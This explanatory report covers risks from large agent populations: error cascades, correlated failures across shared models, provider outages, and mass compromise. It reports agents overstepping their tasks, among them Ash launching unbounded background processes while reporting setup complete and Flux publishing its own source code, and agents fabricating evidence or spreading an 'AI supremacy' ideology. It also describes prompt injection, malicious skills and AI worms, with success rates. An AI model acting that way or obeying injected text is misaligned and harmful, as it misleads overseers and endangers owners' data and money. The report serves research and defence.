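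Several failures came from ordinary-looking requests. A researcher asked an agent, Ash, to note in a file when it had last checked that file, and to keep checking whether the note was out of date. Ash started two background programs with no end point and reported that the set-up was complete. In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. Nine days later they were still doing so and had used about 60,000 tokens (roughly 45,000 words), which costs little. They had also taken on a project nobody had given them, a set of rules for coordinating agents.

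Some mistakes would have been impossible with a single agent. Flux read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second Flux, and began publishing its own source code so the two could compare. Ash correctly described the problem but did nothing to stop it. Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested a much larger group for weaknesses. More than 100 agents, each acting for a person, could post in a forum, send messages and trade on an internal platform. Most of the tests were deliberate attacks. In one, a single malicious message circulated among a test group of six agents for over twelve minutes, until they reached a limit on how many actions they could take.

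A test with a false rumour is more informative about honest mistakes. The researchers got one agent to post an invented accusation against another and prompted a few more to support it. In total, 42 agents wrote 299 comments, and some made up evidence of their own. One agent called the discussion "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The researchers planted this rumour, but an agent could start one by accident, as the invented contact list shows, and the other agents would have no way to tell the difference.

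A group of agents can also perform badly when none of them passes on anything false. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Under ideal search conditions, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so answering fast gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality. This may do little harm to a single customer, but if most customers use such agents, businesses have a reason to spend money on answering faster instead of improving what they sell.

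Darius and colleagues make the same point in theory, that a system can behave badly even when all its parts behave well. Tests of single agents therefore can't show whether a large population of them is safe.

### From six agents to millions

Tests of small groups of agents can't show how often agents fail, but a single clear example can show that a failure is possible. Shapira and colleagues say that they wanted to find such examples and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Their twenty researchers were looking for failures, and attempts that found none often went unrecorded, so dividing the failures by the number of recorded attempts would not give a valid estimate of the risk.

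Even careful experiments can miss rare failures. If 300 trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks would take about three million trials without one. Yet if ten million agents each carried out one task a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean about ten failures a day.

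The connections between agents are even harder to reproduce. Six agents form 15 pairs, 100 agents form 4,950, and a million form about 500 billion. Most of those pairs would never interact, but how far an error can travel depends largely on which ones do. Microsoft's test could not have shown this, because each agent forwarded the message to only one other. An experiment in which researchers decide which agents can talk to each other also can't measure how many others each agent would pass an error to, on average, in everyday use. That average determines whether a cascade grows. Reid and colleagues add that agents adapt to one another and that the same starting point can lead to different results, so each test needs many expensive repetitions.

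Laboratory results could overstate or understate the risk. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unusually wide permissions and used software at an early stage, and real owners may be more careful. But the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to start, and people initiated most of what the agents did, so they acted independently less than a newer version might. The experiment also lasted only two weeks, too short to reveal an error that takes months to spread through suppliers' records.

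### Whether more agents mean more checking

A sceptic can reply that each additional agent can also check the others' work. Human organisations do this when one employee prepares a payment and another approves it. If one checking agent catches 90% of errors and a second independently catches 90% of the rest, only one error in a hundred gets past both.

Checking doesn't have to be very good to stop a cascade. Suppose that each agent with a wrong belief would pass it on to an average of 1.5 others. By Nagaraj and Lee's formula, the cascade would keep growing if no errors were caught, but it would die out if the receiving agents caught more than a third of them. If they caught 40%, for example, the average would fall to 0.9, and one error would reach about ten agents in total. This is a strong argument against assuming that errors will spread without limit just because agents are connected.

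In some experiments, agents also passed warnings to each other. In *Agents of Chaos*, the same researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move files. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the requests looked like an attempt to explore their computers, and Mira decided to refuse them in future. In a larger experiment by Microsoft Research, a few agents began posting warnings without being told to, and one wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later used the statement's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

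The calculation holds only if the checkers are reasonably likely to catch the particular error that is spreading. A checker that catches 40% of errors on average may catch nearly all of one kind and none of another. If the checkers all run on the same model, they could easily all miss the same kind of error, and the average for that kind would return to 1.5 however many agents checked it.

Agents also tend to defer to one another. Models learn in training to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues cite work by Weng and others showing that a range of leading models move towards the majority's answer even when it is wrong. A tenth agent that agrees because nine others did adds almost no evidence that the answer is right. The agents in the AI Village kept one another searching even though they came from different companies.

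Two agents, Doug and Mira, made a subtler checking mistake. A researcher emailed them, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly suspected a trick. To make sure, they sent a message to the chat account asking whether it was genuine, and the reply was yes. They congratulated each other on catching the deception, but a thief who had stolen the account would have given the same answer.

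The most useful checks rely on something that the agents' conversation cannot change, such as a program's test results or the account number in a supplier's original contract. An agent that looks up the contract can catch an error that ten other agents have already accepted. It has to check before the payment is sent, and it needs the power to hold the payment, because recognizing an error is not enough to stop it, as when Ash understood Flux's confusion but let it continue.

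## Failures shared by agents that run on the same model

Correlated failures come from a shared cause, so they can occur in agents that have no contact with each other, whereas a mistake can spread from one agent to another only through some contact, such as a message or a shared file.

When many agents fail together, the common cause is often the model they share. A provider runs many copies of one model, and all the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If a model reads "1.500 euros" on a German invoice as one and a half euros instead of fifteen hundred, it may do so for both a dentist in Leeds and a haulier in Lyon. An update can introduce such a mistake overnight, so an agent can start failing even though its owner has changed nothing. If the provider's servers go down, every agent that relies on them stops.

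Many agents can also receive the same unusual input. Nagaraj and Lee describe a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that reversed the colours of a signal, so that red stood for good news and green for bad. The researchers restated the unchanged probabilities in full, but about a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors, such as buying on bad news. If a popular finance website reversed its colours in this way, many of the agents that read it could make the same error at the same time.

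### How correlation changes the total loss

Suppose a million agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of an error that costs the owner $500. If the errors are unrelated, about 100 agents fail each day, give or take 10, and the total cost is about $50,000. An insurer could cover everyone for 5 cents a day each, plus its expenses.

Now suppose that one shared fault causes all the failures and has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any day. Each owner's risk is unchanged, and losses still average $50,000 a day over the long run. But on almost every day there are no losses, and about once in 27 years a single day costs $500 million. The insurer would need all of that money at once, which is why insurers fear simultaneous claims.

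The variance of the total loss measures how far it tends to stray from its average:

Variance of the total = *nσ²*[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of agents. The variance of one agent's loss, *σ²*, is the average squared distance between its loss on a given day and its average loss. The correlation between any two agents' losses, *ρ*, is 0 if their failures are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Each agent adds *σ²* to the variance of the total loss, plus *ρσ²* for each of the *n* − 1 other agents. With a million agents, there are so many pairs that even a small *ρ* greatly increases the variance of the total loss.

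The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of the swings in dollars. It is about $5 for one agent in this example. The table adds two cases in which a shared fault hits only some of the agents. The average loss is $50,000 a day in every row.

| Agents hit by each fault | Correlation *ρ* | How often a fault strikes | Cost of each fault | Standard deviation of the daily total |
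|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | About 100 times a day | $500 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 | Every 100 days | $5 million | $500,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 | Every 2.7 years | $50 million | $1.6 million |
| All | 1 | Every 27 years | $500 million | $5 million |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents' failures would be very hard to notice by comparing two agents, but it makes the swings in total losses a hundred times as large as they would be if the agents failed independently. Past losses also give little warning. If a shared fault hits every agent once in 27 years on average, there is a 93% chance that it won't occur in a given two-year period, and agents have been in wide use for only about two years.

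### A shock that a larger fleet does not dilute

Nagaraj and Lee build a shared fault into their model of a "fleet", a population of agents. They write the harm from agent *k* during one episode of work as

*L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + *ξ*ₖ

The common shock, *J*, is usually zero, but with probability *p* it has size *M*. Agent *k*'s exposure to the shock is *a*ₖ, and *ξ*ₖ is the harm from the agent's own errors, which are unrelated to other agents' errors. Nagaraj and Lee look at the fleet's average harm in the worst 5% of episodes, which banks call expected shortfall. They prove that if the average exposure is 1 and the shock is no more common than those worst episodes, this figure approaches *Mp*/0.05 + *μ* as the fleet grows, where *μ* is the average harm from an agent's own errors.

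In the paper's numerical example, the shock has size 1 and a probability of 3%, and *μ* is 0.15. Of the worst five episodes in a hundred, three include the shock and cause an average harm of 1.15 per agent, while the other two cause 0.15. The average of the five is 0.75, compared with 0.18 over all episodes. Without the shock, a very large fleet would have an average harm close to 0.15 even in its worst episodes, because the agents' separate errors would average out, but adding agents does not reduce the harm per agent from the shock. In a simulation with up to 2,048 agents, the average harm over the worst 5% of episodes settled at 0.752.

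One of their applications is a fleet of agents that write, merge and release code, all using the same model and development tools. The common shock could be a poisoned software package or a model update that worsens every agent's judgement at once. They suggest a remedy that programmers already use, the staged release, in which a change reaches a few machines first. If a bad update reached only a tenth of the agents before someone stopped it, the 0.75 in the numerical example would fall to 0.21.

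Nagaraj and Lee chose all of these numbers to illustrate how the model behaves, and they call estimating the real ones the central open problem. The theorem mostly restates what bankers have long known, that diversification doesn't remove a shared risk. It is still unknown how large and how frequent the shocks are, and how many agents would escape one because they run on a different AI model.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

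*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Among the 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

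Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, so a firm would have gained almost no variety by using both. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

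The comparison with random choice probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will also be counted as sharing an error.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents from four model families forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.679 if they ran on the same model and 0.396 if they ran on different ones. The variance formula implies that the average of *n* agents whose errors have correlation *ρ* is only as reliable as the average of *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. Ten agents on the same model were therefore about as reliable as 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten on different models about as reliable as 2.2.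 At a correlation of 0.396, even a million agents would be only as reliable as 2.5 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents on the same model was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%. This difference is well within the margin of error, so the nine additional agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found still higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three good forecasters all give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be the same size and in the same direction. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

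*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compared models and people in coordination games, in which a player's reward can depend on matching a partner's choice. Even when nothing rewarded agreement, the models' choices were substantially more alike than people's.

Given these experiments, models from different companies are unlikely to fail independently, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is. Using a different model still helps, since 0.396 is well below 0.679. The tests cover answers to questions, not actions in real accounts, and nobody has measured how often two people's agents make the same mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, on the same day.

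### Why everyone may choose the same model

Firms may have good reasons to choose the same model even if the result is bad for everyone collectively. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that sharing one algorithm can lower total welfare even when that algorithm is more accurate than each alternative. For example, suppose two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other, using the same algorithm's ranking. An excellent applicant whom the algorithm underrates misses both jobs. If each firm made its own ranking, one might still notice her, even if its judgement were a little worse on average than the algorithm's.

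Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used one of the language models, picked at random, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so shared errors do not explain the whole gap.

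Other theorists are less worried. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on how much welfare a hiring market of this kind can lose and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk" there. Peng and Garg, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that applicants may even gain on average, because those with several offers can choose the job they prefer. These results are more reassuring about hiring than about agents that pay the wrong account. A firm that passes over one applicant usually hires another, which preserves most of the value, but nothing comparable makes up for a payment to the wrong account. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) adds that the theory has mostly dealt with one-off decisions, while agents keep acting in situations that their earlier errors have changed.

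The danger also depends on market share, because a fault at one provider can affect only the agents that use it. In the million-agent example, a fault at a provider with 30% of the agents could cause a loss of $150 million in a day. Reliable figures for these shares are hard to find. The British regulators' figure of 79% for the three largest cloud and computing providers doesn't show which models the firms' agents use. In 2024 Todd Phillips warned in a brief for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, that the market for agents might become an oligopoly or even a natural monopoly, with a single point of failure for a large part of the population.

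### When a provider goes down

Outages are the best-documented shared failures. They usually do less harm than a bad model update would, because an agent that cannot reach its model stops instead of acting wrongly. But an outage in the middle of a task can still cause errors. For example, an agent that is cut off after paying an invoice but before recording the payment may pay it again when it restarts.

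In June 2025 a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. OpenAI reported that at the peak about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, as did 25% of requests through its API, which other companies' software uses to connect to its models. Products built on those models failed as well. Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025) records that one of them, Prepr, had trouble with its AI features for almost 20 hours.

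Anthropic's outage of March 2, 2026 left thousands of people unable to use Claude (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)*, 2026). Most of those who reported problems could not log in. Anthropic said at one point that its API was working as intended (Business Today, *Anthropic's Claude AI faces service disruption, thousands report outage*, 2026), but it also found that some API functions had failed. A login failure like this could lock an owner out of the website while their agent keeps working through the API.

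OpenAI's *Elevated Errors On API* (2026) shows that errors rose in 14 parts of its API at once on November 9, 2026. On November 23, all of Anthropic's main models had problems together for 1 hour and 18 minutes, affecting the chatbot, the coding agent Claude Code, the office agent Cowork and the API, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Spreading work over several Claude models would have been little protection that day, and a second provider would have helped more. ChatGPT also had a fault that day, but it began more than four hours after Claude had recovered, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

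These interruptions are short compared with the time the services work. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* counted 17 Claude incidents totaling about 14 hours in the year to August 2026, though an outside tracker may miss partial faults. OpenAI reported 99.97% uptime for its API in September 2026, which would mean less than three hours of downtime a year. ChatGPT's agent feature had lower uptime, at 99.55%, which would mean about 39 hours a year.

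If two providers each failed for 14 hours a year at unrelated times, both would be down together for little more than a minute a year. In practice they share suppliers, and a common dependency "becomes visible only during failures", according to ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025). On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) gives the downtime as about five and a half hours. Not all of Cloudflare's customers had trouble. According to the ThousandEyes analysis, the failures seemed to be concentrated among those that used Cloudflare's tool for telling automated visitors from people.

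### Different users, fast repairs and weaker models

Real agents are arguably much less alike than those in the million-agent example, because they have different instructions, tools and permissions. An agent that can't spend money can't lose $500 by paying the wrong person, whichever model it uses. Tools can also add variety. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 agents that each build an investment portfolio by a different method. If they all share a model, their errors could turn the 21 methods into "a single hidden bet", but ordinary programs do the calculations, which lowers the risk.

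Different instructions alone seem to help less. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others in which a model's outputs stayed similar despite changes to the prompt or to the setting that controls randomness. Even if differences between owners protected 99% of a million agents from a shared fault, the other 1% would lose $5 million on the day it struck. Such differences therefore make the largest losses less likely, but the losses still wouldn't be spread out at a steady $50,000 a day.

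Central repair is a stronger defence. On November 23, Anthropic identified the cause within 8 minutes of its first public notice and released a fix 18 minutes after the notice. If the million agents had run on thousands of unrelated programs, thousands of teams would have had to do the same work. A fast repair also limits losses. Suppose each agent makes one payment a day, at a random time, and a fault sends every payment to the wrong account. A provider that stops the fault after 18 minutes lets through about 12,500 payments worth $6.25 million, compared with $500 million over a full day.

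That calculation assumes that somebody notices the fault at once. An outage produces error messages within seconds, but an agent that pays the wrong account may report success. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), dated October 27, mentioned only "a potential issue" and did not describe what users were experiencing. If nobody notices a payment fault until the next day, the central fix comes after all the money has gone. A staged release would at least limit how many agents had the fault by then.

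Using a variety of models can also be expensive. If the alternatives to the best model fail twice as often, a million agents spread over many weaker models lose $100,000 a day instead of $50,000, even if their failures are unrelated. Over 27 years that comes to about $1 billion, compared with $500 million lost in a single day with one shared model. The extra $500 million is worth paying only if losing money all at once does much more damage than losing it gradually, for example because it bankrupts insurers or stops a payment system. An individual owner has little reason to choose a weaker model, since it doubles her expected loss from about $18 a year to $36, and most of the protection goes to other people.

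## Attacks that take over many users' agents at once

An attacker can deliberately cause the kind of shared failure that a bad update causes by accident. Attackers can buy access to a popular model, search privately for a weakness, and choose when to use it against other people's agents. A *mass compromise* occurs when one attacker or one attack takes over many users' agents. It requires a way to make agents follow the attacker's instructions and a way to reach many of them. During 2026 the best models became much harder to trick, but attackers could often reach many agents just by publishing a free add-on.

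### Why an agent may obey a stranger

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The harness can label each part of the stream, and developers train models to give the owner's words more weight than a stranger's. But the labels are also text, and the model learned to respect them from examples, so it may fail to do so when it reads text unlike those examples. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in OpenClaw, where the model can give a message from any participant in a shared chat as much weight as one from the owner.

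Databases once had a similar problem. Websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command in the box meant for his name and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no equally firm separation, and a complete one would make agents less useful. An owner who writes "do what my accountant asks in her email" wants the agent to follow instructions in an email. Information can also direct what an agent does, as when the account number on an invoice determines where the money goes. The agent has to judge what to obey from the meaning and the sender, and it can get this wrong.

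Browser agents are especially exposed to hostile instructions. Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document, advertisement or script they load could contain such instructions, and that the agents can also fill in forms and download files. Advertisements may matter most for a mass compromise, because an advertising network can place the same text on thousands of unrelated sites.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

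In a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had rates of 2.6% and 2.8%. In Anthropic's own tests of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic reports that resistance to prompt injection was the model's largest improvement in the company's agent safety tests.

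The figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark, so its rate is presumably below 2.0%. The card also notes that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This is worrying in an agent, because a hostile message may well claim to come from someone with the right to give orders. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the next round of tests.

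It is impressive that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. They were not, and real attackers will look for methods the testers didn't think of. The result also applies only to Anthropic's own software, so an owner who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get all the same protection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

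Many owners of personal agents don't use the models with the best scores. Zhang and colleagues chose four of their five test models because they ranked among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models. Together, the four processed over 3 trillion tokens a month. The attacks in *ClawWorm* succeeded against them in 40% to 84% of trials. These rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the attacker in *ClawWorm* could hold a conversation of up to eight turns and restart it twice. But the difference is so large that the choice of model must explain much of it.

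### What a low rate means for millions of agents

If the 15 attempts on Opus 5 were independent and equally likely to succeed, each had a 1 − 0.98^(1/15) chance of success, or about 0.13%. A single owner could reasonably ignore that risk, but if ten million agents each read one hostile page, about 13,000 would obey it. An agent that read one such page every day would have a 39% chance of obeying at least one within a year.

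But copies of a model tend to fail on the same texts, so most hostile pages would take over almost no agents, while a few would take over a large share of the agents that read them. Attackers can improve their odds of publishing one of those few by trying 10,000 texts on a copy of the model, at little cost and no risk, and publishing only the one that worked best. A test's average success rate is a poor guide to how well that text would work.

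Once a provider recognises the attack text, it can block that text for every agent on its model. The harm therefore depends on how many agents read the text before anybody notices, so attackers who want to do a lot of harm will look for a place that very many agents visit.

### Malicious skills

A *skill* is an add-on package, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent new abilities, such as posting on a social network or trading cryptocurrency. OpenClaw has a public marketplace for skills called ClawHub. When Zhang and colleagues examined it in early 2026, anyone could publish a skill there after an automated malware scan, and a skill ran with all the permissions of the agent that installed it. An attacker who publishes a hostile skill can therefore skip much of the work of prompt injection, because the owner or the agent itself installs it.

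Published counts of malicious skills vary widely. In early 2026, the security firm Koi Security found 341 among 2,857 skills (12%). Another analysis counted 1,184. *ClawdPwned*, an audit for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, classified 49 of 2,556 skills (2%) as likely malicious.

Part of the difference probably comes from timing. ClawHub was growing fast while removing bad packages, so a count of everything that ever appeared there will exceed a one-day snapshot. The totals also depend on whether analysts count packages or attackers. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 malicious skills to a single campaign, which uploaded similar malware under many names. An analyst who treated those as one attack would have reported seven cases instead of 341.

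Analysts also disagree about what counts as "malicious". One skill on the *ClawdPwned* list collects the owner's full credit card details and buys things without further approval. This could be a setup for theft, but a shopping add-on does need a way to pay, so its author may only have been reckless. It is much harder to excuse another skill that claimed to help with job applications but used a disguised installer to take login details and security codes. The audit's percentages also need careful reading. It reports that 92.4% of malicious skills involved disclosing sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so the figure must describe some other, probably larger, group of skills.

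The danger to society depends on how many people installed these skills, and that number is unknown. One malicious package installed by half of a marketplace's customers would do more harm than a thousand that nobody uses. Download counts are a weak substitute, since they include repeat downloads and automated scans. The available evidence shows that attackers found it easy to get onto ClawHub, but not how many agents they took over.

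### Exposed installations

Attackers can also search the internet directly for exposed copies of OpenClaw. The scanning firm Censys counted about 21,000 copies at the end of January 2026, and other estimates run as high as the 135,000 that ClawBeat reports. People were installing the program quickly in those weeks, so two accurate scans taken two weeks apart could differ considerably. Scans also use different criteria to recognise a copy, and they may count the same copy twice if its internet address changes.

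A stranger who can reach a copy may still be unable to control it, because it may require a password. Zhang and colleagues analysed 82 OpenClaw settings files published on GitHub and found that 62% required some form of login, but only two of the 14 files from active deployments did. People who publish their settings are not typical owners, and 14 is a tiny sample, so these shares can't be used to estimate how many of the 135,000 exposed copies lack a login. They do show that not every exposed copy can be assumed to be open.

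### The Cline package and the Moltbook database

Software packages can spread an attack to many computers even faster than skills can, because programmers' tools often download new versions automatically. In February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of the command-line program for Cline, a coding agent. It installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who updated, without their knowledge. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline's developers withdrew it, though the number of machines affected may be lower.

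Prompt injection probably helped the attacker get in. Days earlier, the security researcher Adnan Khan had warned that an outsider could use it to manipulate an AI agent that sorted bug reports for Cline, and then obtain the keys for publishing new versions. If that is how the attacker got in, deceiving one agent was enough to change the software on thousands of computers. OpenClaw is not malware, and there seems to be no public evidence of theft from the affected computers, but the attacker could have installed malware instead.

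One person can also reach many agents through a central database. In January 2026 Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, discovered that the database of Moltbook, the social network for agents, was completely open. It exposed 1.5 million API keys (passwords for programs), 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, according to *Prompt Worms*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community. Most of the keys were probably for Moltbook itself, since their number roughly matches the number of agent accounts there. A thief could use such a key to post under an agent's name, but not to open its owner's bank account.

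The open database also let outsiders rewrite any post on the site, so an attacker could have put hostile instructions into posts that agents were already reading. *Prompt Worms* puts the potential audience at hundreds of thousands of agents every four hours. That figure is doubtful, because Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the accounts, and *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of agents that interacted on Moltbook at its peak in the tens of thousands. Even so, few attackers have ever been able to reach so many agents at once. Nobody appears to have used the vulnerability for a mass takeover before Moltbook fixed it.

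Nearly all the public figures on these incidents count exposed agents, meaning those an attacker could have reached. Only the Cline incident provides a usable count of agents that were taken over, and there are no measured figures for financial losses. Estimates of total losses can therefore vary widely. If 1% of 135,000 exposed installations had fallen to attackers and each owner had lost $500, the total would be $675,000. If half had fallen and each owner had lost $5,000, it would be about $340 million, or 500 times as much. Both guesses are consistent with the published counts, although thefts of hundreds of millions of dollars would probably have produced many complaints by now.

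### When an attack spreads from agent to agent

A poisoned skill or package harms only those who install it, whereas a self-spreading attack, or worm, makes each agent it takes over pass it on to others. A worm dies out if *R*, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises, is below 1. An outbreak that starts with one agent then reaches an average of 1/(1 − *R*) agents in total. This average is five at *R* = 0.8, but it rises quickly as *R* approaches 1, to 20 at *R* = 0.95 and 100 at *R* = 0.99. If an attacker first takes over 1,000 agents through a malicious skill, and each starts a chain with *R* = 0.8, the total reaches about 5,000. Even a worm that dies out can therefore multiply the damage of an ordinary attack by five.

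If each compromised agent infects more than one other on average, an outbreak can grow, but it may also die out by chance in its first rounds. If the number of further victims per agent varies randomly around an average of 1.5 (following a Poisson distribution), 42% of outbreaks that begin with one agent die out. If an attacker starts with ten agents, the chance that all ten chains die out is only about 1 in 6,000.

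*R* is roughly the number of different agents that a compromised agent contacts before somebody cleans it up, multiplied by the chance that each contact compromises the other agent. Researchers have measured that chance in laboratory experiments, but they set the number of contacts themselves.

### Worms in the laboratory

In March 2024 researchers at Cornell Tech, the Technion and the software company Intuit presented Morris II, an AI worm named after the 1988 Morris internet worm. They showed that a hostile message could make an AI email assistant leak personal data, send spam and infect other assistants. They tested it only in a controlled environment, not on any publicly available assistant, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems*. They expected such worms to appear in the wild within two to three years, or by March 2027, according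 to Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here* (2024).

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw on computers they had isolated from the public internet. The first version of their paper reported success in 64.5% of 1,800 trials on four models. The latest version, in which they call the attack AgentWorm, adds a fifth model and reports success in 63% of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the hostile instructions survived a restart and the agent carried them out and then passed them on. The table gives the success rate for each route by which the attack arrived.

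| Model | Web page | Malicious skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

Malicious skills were the most reliable attack route in almost all cases. GLM-5 resisted most attacks through web pages and messages but accepted nine in ten malicious skills, so a model that behaves cautiously in conversation may still follow malicious instructions in the skills it installs. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2, from 54% of trials on the first attempt to 78% within three.

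Some agents passed on an attack without carrying it out themselves. Kimi-K2.5 stored the hostile instructions in 65% of trials, acted on them in 48% and spread them in 55%. The owner of an agent that only spreads the attack sees no damage and so has no reason to investigate. In 90 further trials, each with five restarts, no agent removed the instructions. Zhang and colleagues also let the attack pass along chains of up to five agents. It covered an average of 4.8 steps when it spread as a skill, but only 3.0 when each agent had to repeat it in a message, because the wording grew vaguer each time.

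The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, an independently developed program with a design similar to OpenClaw's, though Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the attack first. It succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for malicious skills on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans skills more thoroughly and loads them only when needed, and both features made the attack harder.

Zhang and colleagues multiply each model's success rate by five, assuming that every agent deals with five others in each round of interaction. This gives reproduction numbers between 2.0 and 4.2, well above the threshold. These are new victims per round, and an agent may stay compromised for many rounds, so *R* over the whole time it is compromised could be higher still. But most real agents probably deal with the same few partners repeatedly, and each partner can become a new victim only once, which would limit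 *R*.

In one simulation of 40,000 agents, a worm's spread levels off at 95% to 97% of them if owners clean up 5% of compromised agents per round, and at 37% to 58% if they clean up half. If owners clean up half and each agent also has only one contact per round instead of five, the outbreak dies out. The forecast thus depends on contact and clean-up rates, for which nobody has real data.

### Ideas that spread among agents

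*Mind Viruses*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, tested whether agents can persuade one another to adopt an idea and pass it on. In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared programming project, and the researchers told one of them to spread an ideology. A passion for whales spread through a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents left their work, wrote code for translating whale calls, and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email.

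Harmful ideas spread less easily. Belief in the supremacy of AI over people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. Even on Gemini, the agents seldom did anything seriously harmful. The most alarming step, an attempt to contact one of the cloud provider's internal services, occurred in one of 20 trials. More often, the agents discussed converting or shutting out those that had not joined them.

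In the other set of experiments, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation, so a message could survive only in their files. This setup is closer to strangers' agents meeting on the internet. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested messages telling agents to take four actions, ranging from planting an advertisement to deleting the owner's files, and found versions of all four that spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A compromised agent infected the next agent in 55% of meetings when it had stored the message in the standing instructions it loads at every start, and in 17% when it had stored the message in another file.

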